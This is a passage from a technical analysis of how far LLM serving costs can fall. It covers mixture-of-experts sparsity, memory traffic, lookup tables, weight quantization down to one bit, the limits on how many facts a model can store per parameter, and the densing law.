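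Other open models have similar designs. According to SemiAnalysis, Kimi K2.5 and K2.7-Code have exactly the same architecture as K2.6. DeepSeek's model card (2026) and technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), give the figures for its V4 models. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* gives those for Moonshot AI's newest model. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) give the figures for A.X K1 and A.X K2, which are part of a Korean government project.

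| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 8 of 256 |
| Kimi K2.5, K2.6, K2.7-Code | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | 8 of 384 |
| A.X K1 | 519 billion | 33 billion | 6.4% | 8 of 192 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 8 of 256 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 6 of 256 |
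| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 6 of 384 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 |

The simplest way to lower the active share is to add experts without increasing the number of parameters each token uses. A.X K2 has 64 more experts per layer than A.X K1, which account for all of its 169 billion additional parameters, but each token still uses 33 billion.

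A token uses 3.1% of the routed experts in DeepSeek-V3 and 1.6% in V4-Pro. The active share of all parameters fell less, because about 21 billion of V4-Pro's active parameters are outside its experts.

### Arithmetic saved and memory traffic saved

A mixture of experts saves arithmetic at any batch size, since each token passes through only k of the E experts. The saving in memory traffic is different, because the server has to read an expert if even one token in the batch needs it. If each token chose its experts independently and all experts were equally popular, the chance that a batch of B tokens leaves a given expert unread would be

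(1 − k/E)^B.

With k = 8, E = 256 and B = 256, this is about 0.03%. On average, the server would skip about one expert in every 13 layers and read all the others.

The table compares the same mixture-of-experts layer, at increasing batch sizes, with a dense layer of the same total size, which uses all its parameters for every token.

| Tokens in the batch | Experts read | Experts read per token | Read per token in the dense layer |
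|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 256 |
| 8 | 57 | 7.2 | 32 |
| 32 | 163 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 64 | 222 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 256 | 256 | 1 | 1 |

With a batch of one, the mixture does 32 times less arithmetic than the dense layer and reads 32 times fewer parameters. With a batch of 256, it still does 32 times less arithmetic per token, but it reads as many parameters as the dense layer. This is why the roofline estimate for the Kimi K2.6 rack counts the full 500 GB at every step.

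Real tokens do not choose experts independently. By the formula, a block of 256 tokens in DiffusionGemma should use all 128 experts in a layer, but it actually uses about 84. Those tokens came from a single answer, and tokens from unrelated conversations probably share fewer experts.

With 256 tokens, the average expert serves only 8 of them, so the rack is still far to the left of its ridge point.

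### How far loss falls as the active share shrinks

Adding experts that a token does not use still improves the model. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured this improvement by training over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and comparing their loss, the average error in predicting text. Their measure, efficiency leverage, is the training compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs. If both models train on the same number of tokens, this is also the ratio of their arithmetic per token, so it applies to inference too.

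The main experiment varied the pool from 2 experts to 256 while keeping the arithmetic per token constant. At every training budget from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 operations, loss fell as the pool grew and was lowest at the sparsest setting, in which a token used 0.8% of the experts.

Ling-mini-beta, built to test these predictions at a larger scale, has 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones. After training on the same trillion tokens, it matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters while needing about a seventh of the arithmetic, but it has 2.9 times as many parameters to store. It reads less data per token than the dense model when serving a single user, but almost three times as much at a batch of a few hundred. At batches large enough for arithmetic to be the bottleneck, it has the advantage again because it needs less arithmetic.

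The gains shrink as the active share falls. With the coefficients that Tian and colleagues fitted, their formula reduces to

leverage ≈ (A + 0.0163)^(−s),

where A is the fraction of experts a token uses, counting shared ones. The exponent s is about 0.65 for a training budget of 10^22 operations and experts of the best size. (This takes the logarithm of the budget to base 10 and that of the expert size to base 2, which reproduces the paper's own prediction of just over 7.)

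| Experts used per token | Leverage over a dense model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 |
| 3.1% | 7.2 |
| 2% | 8.6 |
| 1% | 10.6 |
| 0.5% | 12.2 |
| Approaching 0% | 14.5 |

Returns flatten once A is near or below 1.6%, because the constant then dominates the sum. Kimi K2.6 uses 2.3% of its experts, for a leverage of about 8. By this formula, a model would need at least about 1/1.8 of K2.6's arithmetic to match it, however many experts it had. More training compute raises s. At 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly what DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro by the same measure, the factor rises from 1.8 to about 2.1.

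These ceilings are uncertain because only the few sparsest runs determine the constant, and the largest budget in the main experiments was one ten-thousandth of V4-Pro's. Developers have since moved in the predicted direction. *Kimi K2* (2025) attributes the model's "ultra-sparse" design to a scaling-law analysis, and Kimi K3 is sparser still, using one in 56 of its routed experts for each token. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 2.5 times the overall scaling efficiency of K2, but that figure also reflects changes to attention, training methods and data.

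Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted scaling laws to over 280 runs with up to 5 billion total parameters and found that mixtures of experts can use memory more efficiently than dense models. A likely reason is that a mixture does less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same total size, so it can train on more data with the same amount of compute.

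The number of active parameters can also fall for reasons other than sparsity. The base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and the base version of DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model in the V3 line, has 37 billion, yet V4-Flash does better on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. By the formula, the change in expert share raises leverage by only about a tenth. DeepSeek credits the improvement to the architecture, data and training.

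### What keeps the active share above zero

Memory capacity is the most obvious limit on adding experts, since each one takes up space that could hold KV caches. A GB200 rack could hold a much larger model than Kimi K2.6 before reaching that limit. A version with 10 trillion parameters and the same 32 billion active would have 5 TB of weights, and reading them a thousand times would take 8.7 seconds. According to the roofline formula for 8,000-token prompts, the rack would need about 8,700 users to reach its full 667,000 output tokens per second, and each user would get 77 tokens per second. Their caches would take up about 2.6 TB, bringing the total to 7.6 TB of the 13.4 TB available.

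Memory would run out at roughly 18 trillion parameters, with 0.2% of them active. Longer conversations would lower that limit. But under the fitted formula, going that far would take 18 times the weights and reduce arithmetic by less than a factor of two, so diminishing returns matter before capacity does.

A layer is not finished until its busiest GPU is, so uneven load leaves the other GPUs waiting. With 870 users, each of the rack's 72 GPUs processes an average of about 97 token-expert pairs per layer. Even if all experts were equally likely to be chosen, chance alone would give the busiest GPU about 120. With 10,000 users, the busiest GPU would have only about 7% more pairs than the average. Using fewer experts per token makes the imbalance worse, since there are fewer pairs to average over.

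In practice, a router sends more tokens to some experts than to others, so developers push it toward balance during training. DeepSeek adjusts a bias on each expert's score and adds a small penalty for extreme imbalance within a sequence. Tian and colleagues found that poor balance raises the loss and shifts the best design toward fewer, larger experts.

Larger experts need less communication per operation. A token's vector must be sent to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results must be sent back. *DeepSeek-V4* counts 6hd operations and 3h bytes of traffic for each token and expert, where h is the length of the vector and d is the expert's inner width. That is 2d operations per byte, or 6,144 for V4-Pro. If a chip's arithmetic rate divided by its link bandwidth is below that ratio, the chip can do all its communication while it computes, and faster links would not help.

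Smaller experts do less arithmetic per byte sent. The best expert size in Tian and colleagues' experiments corresponds to an inner width of about 1,200 for V4-Pro's vector, compared with 3,072 in V4-Pro itself. Experts that small would need about 2.6 times the link bandwidth, which may be one reason DeepSeek uses larger ones.

Estimates of the time spent on communication vary widely. DeepSeek's profiling found that communication within a layer takes less time than arithmetic, and overlapping the two sped up inference by 1.50 to 1.73 times. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control on MoE* (2026), a simulation study, puts communication at 89% of the completion time for Kimi K3 and 96% for V4-Flash. Those figures are averages over many network designs and ways of dividing the model. For Kimi K3, the average run took 1.29 seconds and the fastest took 0.23, so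 much of the delay comes from poor configurations.

Shortening the vector before sending it to the experts can cut the traffic, as in *LatentMoE* (2026). Kimi K3 shortens it from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. *LatentMoE* projects that a trillion-parameter model built this way would be as accurate as an ordinary one with 1.35 trillion parameters, though the projection comes from a fitted curve and a simulator.

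A router also has to choose well, and a larger pool of experts makes this harder. While training V4, DeepSeek found that sudden jumps in loss consistently came with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that routing seemed to make them worse. One remedy, Anticipatory Routing, is to choose experts using an older copy of the model's parameters. It makes training about 20% slower while it is on, so DeepSeek switches it on only after a jump. DeepSeek says it does not yet understand why the method works.

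The router currently adds little arithmetic. In K2.6, scoring the 384 experts takes less than 1% as much arithmetic as running the nine that a token uses, and the two would be equal at about 55,000 experts per layer. Routing in two stages, first to a group and then to an expert, would make that number much higher.

Some computation doesn't go through the experts. If Kimi K2.6 skipped its experts, a token would still use about 8 billion parameters, so using fewer expert parameters per token can cut the arithmetic on the model's weights at most fourfold. For V4-Pro the limit is a factor of 2.3. Tian and colleagues found little change in loss when attention took from 20% to 50% of the arithmetic, so developers can trim the computation outside the experts somewhat.

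These are all engineering limits or fitted trends, not proven floors. Arithmetic alone may not have a meaningful floor, because a computer can use more memory to do less arithmetic. In principle, a table could store the next-token probabilities for every possible context, and producing a token would take one lookup. For contexts of just three tokens from K2.6's vocabulary of 160,000, the table would need 4 × 10^15 entries, and each further token of context would multiply that number by 160,000. A useful lower bound would have to cover arithmetic and memory together.

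### Fetching vectors instead of computing them

A table becomes practical if it covers only short phrases and a neural network handles everything else. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, a paper from Peking University and DeepSeek, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) built such a table, called Engram. They built it because models use several layers to recognize fixed expressions. In one example, a model needed six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person.

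For each token, Engram looks up two phrases, the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capitalization. A hash function, which assigns each input a fixed but seemingly random number, converts each phrase into positions in several tables, and the model fetches the vectors stored there. Unrelated phrases can share a position, so the model compares the fetched vectors with its current state, scales them by a number between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the token's vector. The model learns the stored vectors in training, like its other parameters.

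To find the best split of parameters between experts and tables, Cheng and colleagues kept the total and active parameter counts constant and moved some of the inactive parameters from experts into Engram's tables. Loss was lowest with 20% to 25% in the tables. In a model of about 10 billion parameters, the lowest loss was 1.711, compared with 1.725 for experts alone. With 60% in the tables, loss was about the same as with none. Above 60%, the model had too few experts left for processing that depends on context.

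At 27 billion parameters, Engram raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, from 57.4 to 60.4, and on a set of reasoning tasks from 50.9 to 55.9. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in the finished model, it kept 29% of its score on trivia questions but 93% on one reading comprehension test. Most of the factual recall therefore depended on the tables. This fits the finding that total parameters predict a model's factual knowledge better than active parameters.

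Lookup relaxes the limits on memory traffic and capacity. A router can't choose experts until the token's vector reaches that layer, so the server has to keep all of them in fast memory. Engram's positions depend only on the text, so the server can compute them before the pass begins. It can keep the tables in the CPU's larger, slower memory and fetch the few vectors it needs while the GPU works on the first layer. Cheng and colleagues put a table of 100 billion parameters in CPU memory on a server with H800 GPUs, and throughput fell by 1.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.8% for one with 8 billion. Both were small dense models, so the test gives little evidence about how lookups would compete with expert traffic in a large mixture-of-experts model.

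If the same split held for Kimi K2.6, about 220 billion parameters could move out of fast memory, and the weight traffic per step would drop from 500 GB to about 390 GB. The rack would be about 1.24 times as fast with 200 users, but no faster past 870 users, where arithmetic is the bottleneck. The split comes from models with an active share of 10%, three times that of K2.6, so the best split for K2.6 may be different.

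In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues attached larger and larger tables, up to about 13 billion parameters, to a fixed model. Loss kept falling along a power law, with almost no added arithmetic. If that trend continued, a smaller network with a large table could eventually match a bigger network without one, which would save arithmetic too. DeepSeek did not include Engram in V4, but the V4 report lists sparser embedding modules of this kind as a direction for future work.

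## The fewest bits per parameter

A rack also reads less data per token if each parameter takes up less memory. A model's precision is the average number of bits it stores per parameter. Kimi K2.6's 500 GB of 4-bit weights would take 2 TB at 16 bits, a common precision for training.

### Stored bits, information and number formats

A format usually takes slightly more bits per weight than its name suggests, because groups of weights share scale factors that also need storing. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, adds one 8-bit scale factor to every 16 weights, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. K2.6 would take about 560 GB if it stored every weight this way.

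Weights can also carry less information than their storage allows. The measure of information here is Shannon entropy, the fewest bits per weight from which a program could rebuild the exact values. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) uses it as the floor for lossless storage. Meta released Llama 3 at 16 bits per weight, but Lifar, Savkin and colleagues (2026), in *WaterSIC*, put its entropy at only about 10.5 bits, so a lossless code could shrink the files by about a third. (How many bits of fact a parameter can memorize is a different quantity again.)

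A chip may multiply weights in a wider format than it stores them in. *QAM-W* (Sharma and Dobek, 2026) stored weights at about 5.5 bits and expanded them to 16 bits before every multiplication, which reduced memory traffic but not arithmetic.

### What each bit is worth

Going below the entropy means changing the weights slightly. Rate-distortion theory gives the least error that any code can achieve with R bits per number. If the numbers follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², the smallest possible mean squared error is

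σ² × 2^(−2R).

Removing one bit doubles the typical error and so quadruples the squared error. The squared error is 1/256 of the variance at 4 bits, 1/64 at 3 bits, 1/16 at 2 bits and 1/4 at 1 bit.

Real weights are only roughly Gaussian. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti, 2026) found a bell shape with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The Gaussian is the hardest distribution to compress for a given variance, so the best code for real weights could do somewhat better than the formula.

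The formula also treats all weights alike, although some matter more than others. Young (2024), in *Foundations of Large Language Model Compression*, worked out how to spread a fixed number of bits over a model's layers, and Young (2025), in *Radio*, restated the rule in rate-distortion terms. In the best allocation, one extra bit of storage reduces the error in the model's output by the same amount whichever layer receives it. If it did not, moving a bit from one layer to another would reduce the total error. This gives each layer

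bits = ½ × log₂(G² × S² ÷ V),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 8. S² is the variance of the layer's weights, G² measures how strongly the model's output responds to changes in them, and V is a threshold that the algorithm adjusts until the average reaches the target.

Suppose two layers are the same size, G² × S² is 16 times larger in one than in the other, and the budget averages 3 bits per weight. The rule gives the more sensitive layer 4 bits per weight and the other 2. The total error is less than half that of giving both layers 3 bits, and an equal split would need about 3.5 bits per weight to match it.

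### How close quantizers come to the bound

The same reasoning applies within a layer. GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds the columns of a weight matrix one after another and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error so far. It uses the same step size for every column, and Lifar and colleagues proved that this can leave it arbitrarily far from the rate-distortion bound, even after lossless compression. Their method, WaterSIC, chooses a step size for each column and comes within 0.255 bits per weight of the bound for Gaussian weights at high precision.

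Those last 0.255 bits are the cost of rounding every weight separately to an evenly spaced grid. A code that rounds several weights together can recover part of it. van der Ouderaa, van Baalen and colleagues (2026), in *Leech Lattice Vector Quantization for Efficient LLM Compression*, rounded 24 weights at a time to points of the Leech lattice, the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions. They compared methods on Gaussian numbers of variance 1, at 2 bits each:

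| Method | Numbers rounded together | Mean squared error | Bits an ideal code would need for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced levels | 1 | 0.15 | 1.37 |
| Best unevenly spaced levels | 1 | 0.12 | 1.53 |
| E8 lattice | 8 | 0.103 | 1.64 |
| Leech lattice | 24 | 0.078 | 1.84 |
| Rate-distortion bound | unlimited | 0.0625 | 2 |

Better codes can save little more space. Closing a 0.255-bit gap to the bound would shrink 4-bit weights by about 6%. Larger savings require models that tolerate more error.

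How much rounding a trained model tolerates depends on the model. Lifar and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia text after adjusting only the scale factors of the rounded weights. Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity rose from 9.76 at full precision to 9.91 at 4 bits, 10.45 at 3, 13.59 at 2 and 30.47 at 1. Qwen3-8B's perplexity did not rise at about 3 bits and rose by under 5% at about 2, where plain GPTQ raised it sixfold.

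Rounding can make a model less capable even when its perplexity improves. When Van der Ouderaa and colleagues rounded Qwen3-8B to 2 bits and tuned its scale factors, its perplexity improved from 8.99 to 7.59, but its MMLU score fell from 74.9 to 69.6.

Models trained on more data tolerate less rounding. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained small models at 16 bits and then rounded the weights. The damage grew with the number of training tokens per parameter, and past a certain point further training made the rounded model worse. They suggest that training on more data packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding destroys more of it.

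### Ternary weights and the argument for a limit

The rate-distortion bound applies to weights that are already fixed. Developers can avoid it by training the model with rounded weights from the start, so that it learns weights that work at low precision. In quantization-aware training, the model computes its predictions with the rounded weights, while the training algorithm updates a full-precision copy.

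Ternary weights are a popular way to use fewer bits per parameter. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale factor, and a choice among three values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Five weights have 243 combinations, which fit in one byte, so in practice each weight can take up 1.6 bits.

Zhang (2026) argues in *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* that 1.58 bits is the lowest workable precision, based on two theorems. The first is that a large enough network with more than one bit per weight can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The second is that there is a function that no network with one-bit weights can approximate to within some fixed error, however wide or deep it is. Zhang calls this failure expressive collapse.

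The proof of collapse uses a function that equals 1 when every input is 0, and equals 0 whenever the first input is more than 0.5 from zero. Zhang assumes that a one-bit network outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0, so its error there is 1.

But the assumption holds only for networks without bias terms, the constants a network adds to its sums. Without them, a ternary or full-precision network of the same kind also outputs 0 at that point, so the example would rule out those networks too. Zhang's networks have bias terms, and with them a one-bit network can output 1 there.

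If the two allowed values are 0 and 1, the conclusion still holds for feed-forward networks, for a simpler reason. Without negative weights, a network's output can never fall as an input rises, but Zhang's function rises and then falls.

Zhang extends the result to weights of −1 and 1, which practical one-bit models use, but the result fails for these weights once the layers have scale factors. Suppose a one-bit network has two copies of every input and every neuron. The two weights applied to each pair of copies add up to −2, 0 or 2, and halving the scale factor turns this sum into a ternary weight. One-bit networks can therefore exactly represent any function that ternary networks can. This construction doubles the width and needs four times as many weights, so it is a poor way to save memory.

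In Zhang's experiments, language models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters, retrained at one bit from their original weights, had much worse perplexity than the trend from 2 to 16 bits predicted. But those models kept the same number of parameters, and a one-bit model can fit more parameters in the same memory.

### More parameters in place of precision

Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) tested that trade directly in *1-Bit Wonder* by training three models, each with roughly 7.8 GB of weights, on about 150 billion tokens each. The low-precision models switched to rounded weights after the first 1,000 training steps. Each block of 64 weights shares a 16-bit scale factor, so the "1-bit" model stores 1.25 bits per weight, which is less than Zhang's limit.

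| | 4 billion parameters, 16 bits | 12 billion, 4 bits | 31 billion, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| Speed for one user (tokens/s) | 89 | 79 | 61 |

The one-bit model did far better than the 16-bit model and slightly better than the 4-bit model on most tests. Therefore, even a proven minimum number of bits per parameter would not set a minimum for a model's total bits.

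Scaling laws for precision put numbers on the trade. Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small models and found that lowering the precision of the weights acts like removing parameters:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ)),

where N is the number of parameters, P is the bits per weight and γ is a fitted constant. Maskey and colleagues refitted the formula for weights with shared scale factors and unevenly spaced levels, and got γ = 3.32. With that value, matching one full-precision parameter takes:

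| Bits stored per parameter | Parameters needed | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.01 | 16.1 |
| 8.25 | 1.09 | 9.0 |
| 4.25 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| 2.25 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 1.25 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Approaching 0 | without limit | 3.3 |

By this formula, the 12-billion-parameter model has about 8.7 billion effective parameters and the 31-billion one has 9.7 billion, which fits the small difference between their scores.

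The total keeps falling as precision drops but never gets below γ, or 3.32 bits. If the trend held all the way down, 4.25-bit weights would be within a factor of 1.8 of the fewest total bits. These figures come from a fitted curve, not a proof. The models had at most 3.9 billion parameters, and no run went below 1.25 bits.

Kumar and colleagues doubted that training below 4 bits was worthwhile, and Maskey and colleagues put the earlier study's optimum at around 6 bits. Part of the disagreement is about whether to count only the weights. Kumar and colleagues also lowered the precision of the KV cache and the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, and found that the losses multiply. If the weights, KV cache and activations all had the same precision and the same γ of 3.32, and cost grew in proportion to parameters times bits, the best precision would be about 6.3 bits. If only the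 weights' precision is lowered, the best precision is the lowest one at which training still works.

Theory so far supports the idea that size can make up for precision. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes existing knowledge of low-precision scaling as mostly empirical. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) analyzes a simplified form of training with randomly rounded numbers and finds that low precision need not keep the error above a fixed minimum if the model's width and training time both grow.

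### The floor in the chip's number formats

Every added parameter also adds a multiplication and an addition. This might not matter on a chip that could do one-bit arithmetic far faster than 4-bit arithmetic, but existing chips multiply only in the formats their designers built in. NVIDIA rates the GB200 rack's arithmetic at precisions down to 4 bits, and the older H100 stops at 8 bits. A GPU also needs both inputs to a matrix multiplication in the same format, as Kumar and colleagues point out, so a server has to expand a one-bit weight before using it.

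The GB200's 4-bit rate applies only if the activations are also in 4 bits. If a server expanded the weights to 8 bits to protect quality, the rack's operations per second would drop by about half, and so would its ceiling of 667,000 tokens per second.

Maskey and colleagues calculated that when NVIDIA's L40S GPU expands all weights to 16 bits, one-bit weights could make a matrix multiplication up to 12.8 times as fast as 16-bit weights for batches of up to 32, and 4-bit weights 3.8 times as fast for batches of up to 111. Past 418 requests neither would help, because arithmetic alone would limit the speed. In tests of a single multiplication for one user, they measured speedups of 7.6 and 3.7 times, which had disappeared by a batch of 256. Even with one user, their 31-billion-parameter model ran more slowly than the two models with fewer parameters and the same memory footprint.

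The Kimi K2.6 rack shows the same effect. Suppose its weights went from about 4 bits to 1.25. The last two columns compare leaving the parameter count unchanged, which would lower quality, with adding enough parameters to make up for the loss. According to the fitted formula, that takes 2.3 times as many parameters, which together need about two-thirds of the original memory traffic. (The estimate keeps attention and the KV cache unchanged, which is generous to the larger model.)

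| Users in the batch | 4-bit weights (tokens/s) | 1.25 bits, same parameters (tokens/s) | 1.25 bits, 2.3 times the parameters (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 206,000 | 562,000 | 291,000 |
| 500 | 447,000 | 667,000 | 394,000 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 667,000 | 394,000 |

At equal quality, one-bit weights raise output by about 40% with 200 users and cut it by about 40% on a full rack. For a provider that can fill its racks, the useful minimum is therefore near the chip's lowest native format, even though the model could use fewer bits. New chips with circuits for one- or two-bit arithmetic would lower that minimum.

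Software can at least adapt the precision to the load. Babaoglu and colleagues proved that a code for Gaussian weights can add precision in stages without using more bits in total than a code designed only for the final precision. They used this principle to build a quantizer that represents weights as sums of stored vectors, some of which a server can skip. A provider could keep one copy of a model, read all of it when the rack is full, and read only part of it when there are few users and memory is the bottleneck, though answers would then be somewhat worse.

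## How small a model can be at a fixed level of capability

Sparser and more coarsely rounded models cost less to run for their size. A provider can also switch to a smaller model that does the same job, until no smaller model can do it. This minimum size is easiest to find for recalling facts, because a model must store any fact it cannot work out, and simple counting gives the least storage needed.

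### Counting what a model can remember

The argument that bounds a model's state applies to its weights too. W parameters of b bits each have at most 2^(bW) possible settings. There are V^K possible sets of K independent facts with V possible values each, and a model that must be able to learn any of them needs a different setting for each, so

W ≥ K × log₂ V ÷ b.

A fact with about a thousand possible values, such as the year a town was founded, carries about 10 bits, so a billion such facts carry about 10 billion bits. If each parameter stores 2 bits of factual information, the model needs about 5 billion parameters.

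The bound is proven only when b is the number of bits the computer stores for each weight. The example uses 2 bits, which is a measured capacity, so the 5 billion figure is an estimate of what a trained network needs.

If the model may make errors and answers correctly with probability p, each fact takes at least

log₂ V − H(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(V − 1) bits,

where H(p) is the same function as in the bound on a model's state. With 1,024 possible values, that is 8.5 bits at 90% accuracy and 4 bits at 50%.

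The argument applies to models that must be able to store any set of facts. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) points out that a developer could write one particular set into the model's architecture and need no parameters. The bits would then be stored in the code instead of the weights.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *MLPs are Hebbians* that any model with a constant number of bits per parameter needs a number of parameters at least proportional to K × log V to store K facts with V possible answers each. They also constructed a feed-forward network, without training it, whose size is within a constant factor of this minimum, provided the vectors for questions and answers point evenly in all directions. The network has to favor the right answer by a clear margin because the attention layers before it pass on slightly noisy questions.

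### How much trained models store

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much knowledge language models can store by training them on invented biographies. The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters, and the biographies covered up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These facts came to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's error on the words that carried the facts to calculate the fewest bits it must have stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the most any model stored was about 1 bit per parameter.

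In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to about 20 million parameters on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 704 bits. The researchers measured memorization as the information in the data minus the length to which the trained model could compress it. As the dataset grew, memorization leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision stored no additional data.

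The measurements differ partly because the tasks do. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could answer questions about facts they had read in many different wordings, while Morris and colleagues' models only had to predict fixed sequences. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer. Their larger models would have made more than 50,000 passes over a dataset just big enough to fill their weights.

This table gives the size of a model that stores the billion 10-bit facts under different assumptions:

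| Assumption | Bits of fact per parameter | Parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven minimum, 16-bit weights | 16 | 0.6 billion | 1.25 GB |
| Proven minimum, 4-bit weights | 4 | 2.5 billion | 1.25 GB |
| Morris and colleagues, trained at 16 bits | 3.6 | 2.8 billion | 5.6 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, rounded to 8 bits | 2 | 5 billion | 5 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 14 billion | 7.1 GB |

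Even under these favorable conditions, trained models use four to six times as much memory as the theorem requires. Rounding the weights to 4 bits after training reduced capacity proportionally more than it reduced memory, though a model trained with rounded weights might do better.

A model trained in the ordinary way may hold far fewer facts than its size allows. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training text was junk, a model's capacity for the useful facts fell 20-fold, even though it saw each of them 100 times. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced the loss to twofold.

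A model can store facts in parameters that it does not use for every token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a mixture of 32 experts that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, and its capacity to store knowledge was only 1.3 times lower than that of a dense model of the same total size. The counting bound therefore sets a minimum on the memory a model needs but not on the arithmetic per token.

### The densing law

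Small models have improved quickly on standard tests. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured the improvement with a quantity called capability density:

density = effective size ÷ actual size.

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a model with 2 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3.

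Xiao and colleagues trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a curve that predicts a model's loss on the tests from its size and the amount of training text. These models did little better than guessing, so Xiao and colleagues used stronger open models to fit a second curve that predicts test score from loss. Working backwards through both curves converts a score into an effective size, which is the number of parameters a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need to get that score.

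*Densing Law of LLMs* reports the capability density, or capability per parameter, of 29 open base models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density at each date doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched or beat it with 35% of the parameters. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for models released between February 2023 and April 2025. At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls about 11-fold a year.

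The reference curve is a weak point because all the reference models have under a billion parameters, which makes an effective size of 50 billion a long extrapolation. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models.

The measure also doesn't separate better methods from longer training. The reference model always gets a trillion tokens, while Morris and colleagues mention a recent 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion. Such a model would look dense even if its developers had found no better methods. The smaller model still lowers the provider's cost per generated token, since the developer pays for training only once, but extra training has diminishing returns and can't keep doubling density every few months indefinitely.

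Xiao and colleagues found that when a model was shrunk by pruning (deleting weights) or distillation (training a small model on a large one's outputs), the smaller version usually had lower density than the original.

If the law applied to every ability, models would soon reach the counting bound. Suppose a trillion-parameter model stores a billion 10-bit facts that its successors must also store. At 2 bits per parameter, the successors need at least 5 billion parameters, 200 times fewer than the original. If the parameter count halved every 3.5 months, it would reach that minimum in about 27 months.

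### Whether facts per parameter have improved

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested whether the densing law holds for obscure facts. Li collected 1,400 questions, mostly from the database Wikidata, records of computer science researchers, and GPT-5, and divided them into seven tiers of 200. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway, and a hard one asks when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded.

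Six models of increasing size define the tiers. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly, and the last tier holds the questions that all six got wrong. Li dropped questions that a smaller model answered correctly but a larger one missed.

Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Li also fitted accuracy to both size and release date for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), whereas the densing law would imply 1.29 points a month.

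Li detected no gain, but the interval includes a modest one. With Li's own slope, the central estimate implies that the parameters needed for a given score fell by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The top of the interval implies a factor of 1.8, still far below 11.

Total parameters predicted the accuracy of the 41 mixtures of experts better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, but the gap in R² overstates the advantage of total parameters. *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) points out that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers R² by itself. When Li's method estimated the size of a model it had not been fitted to, it was typically off by a factor of 1.69 for active parameters and 1.49 for total parameters.

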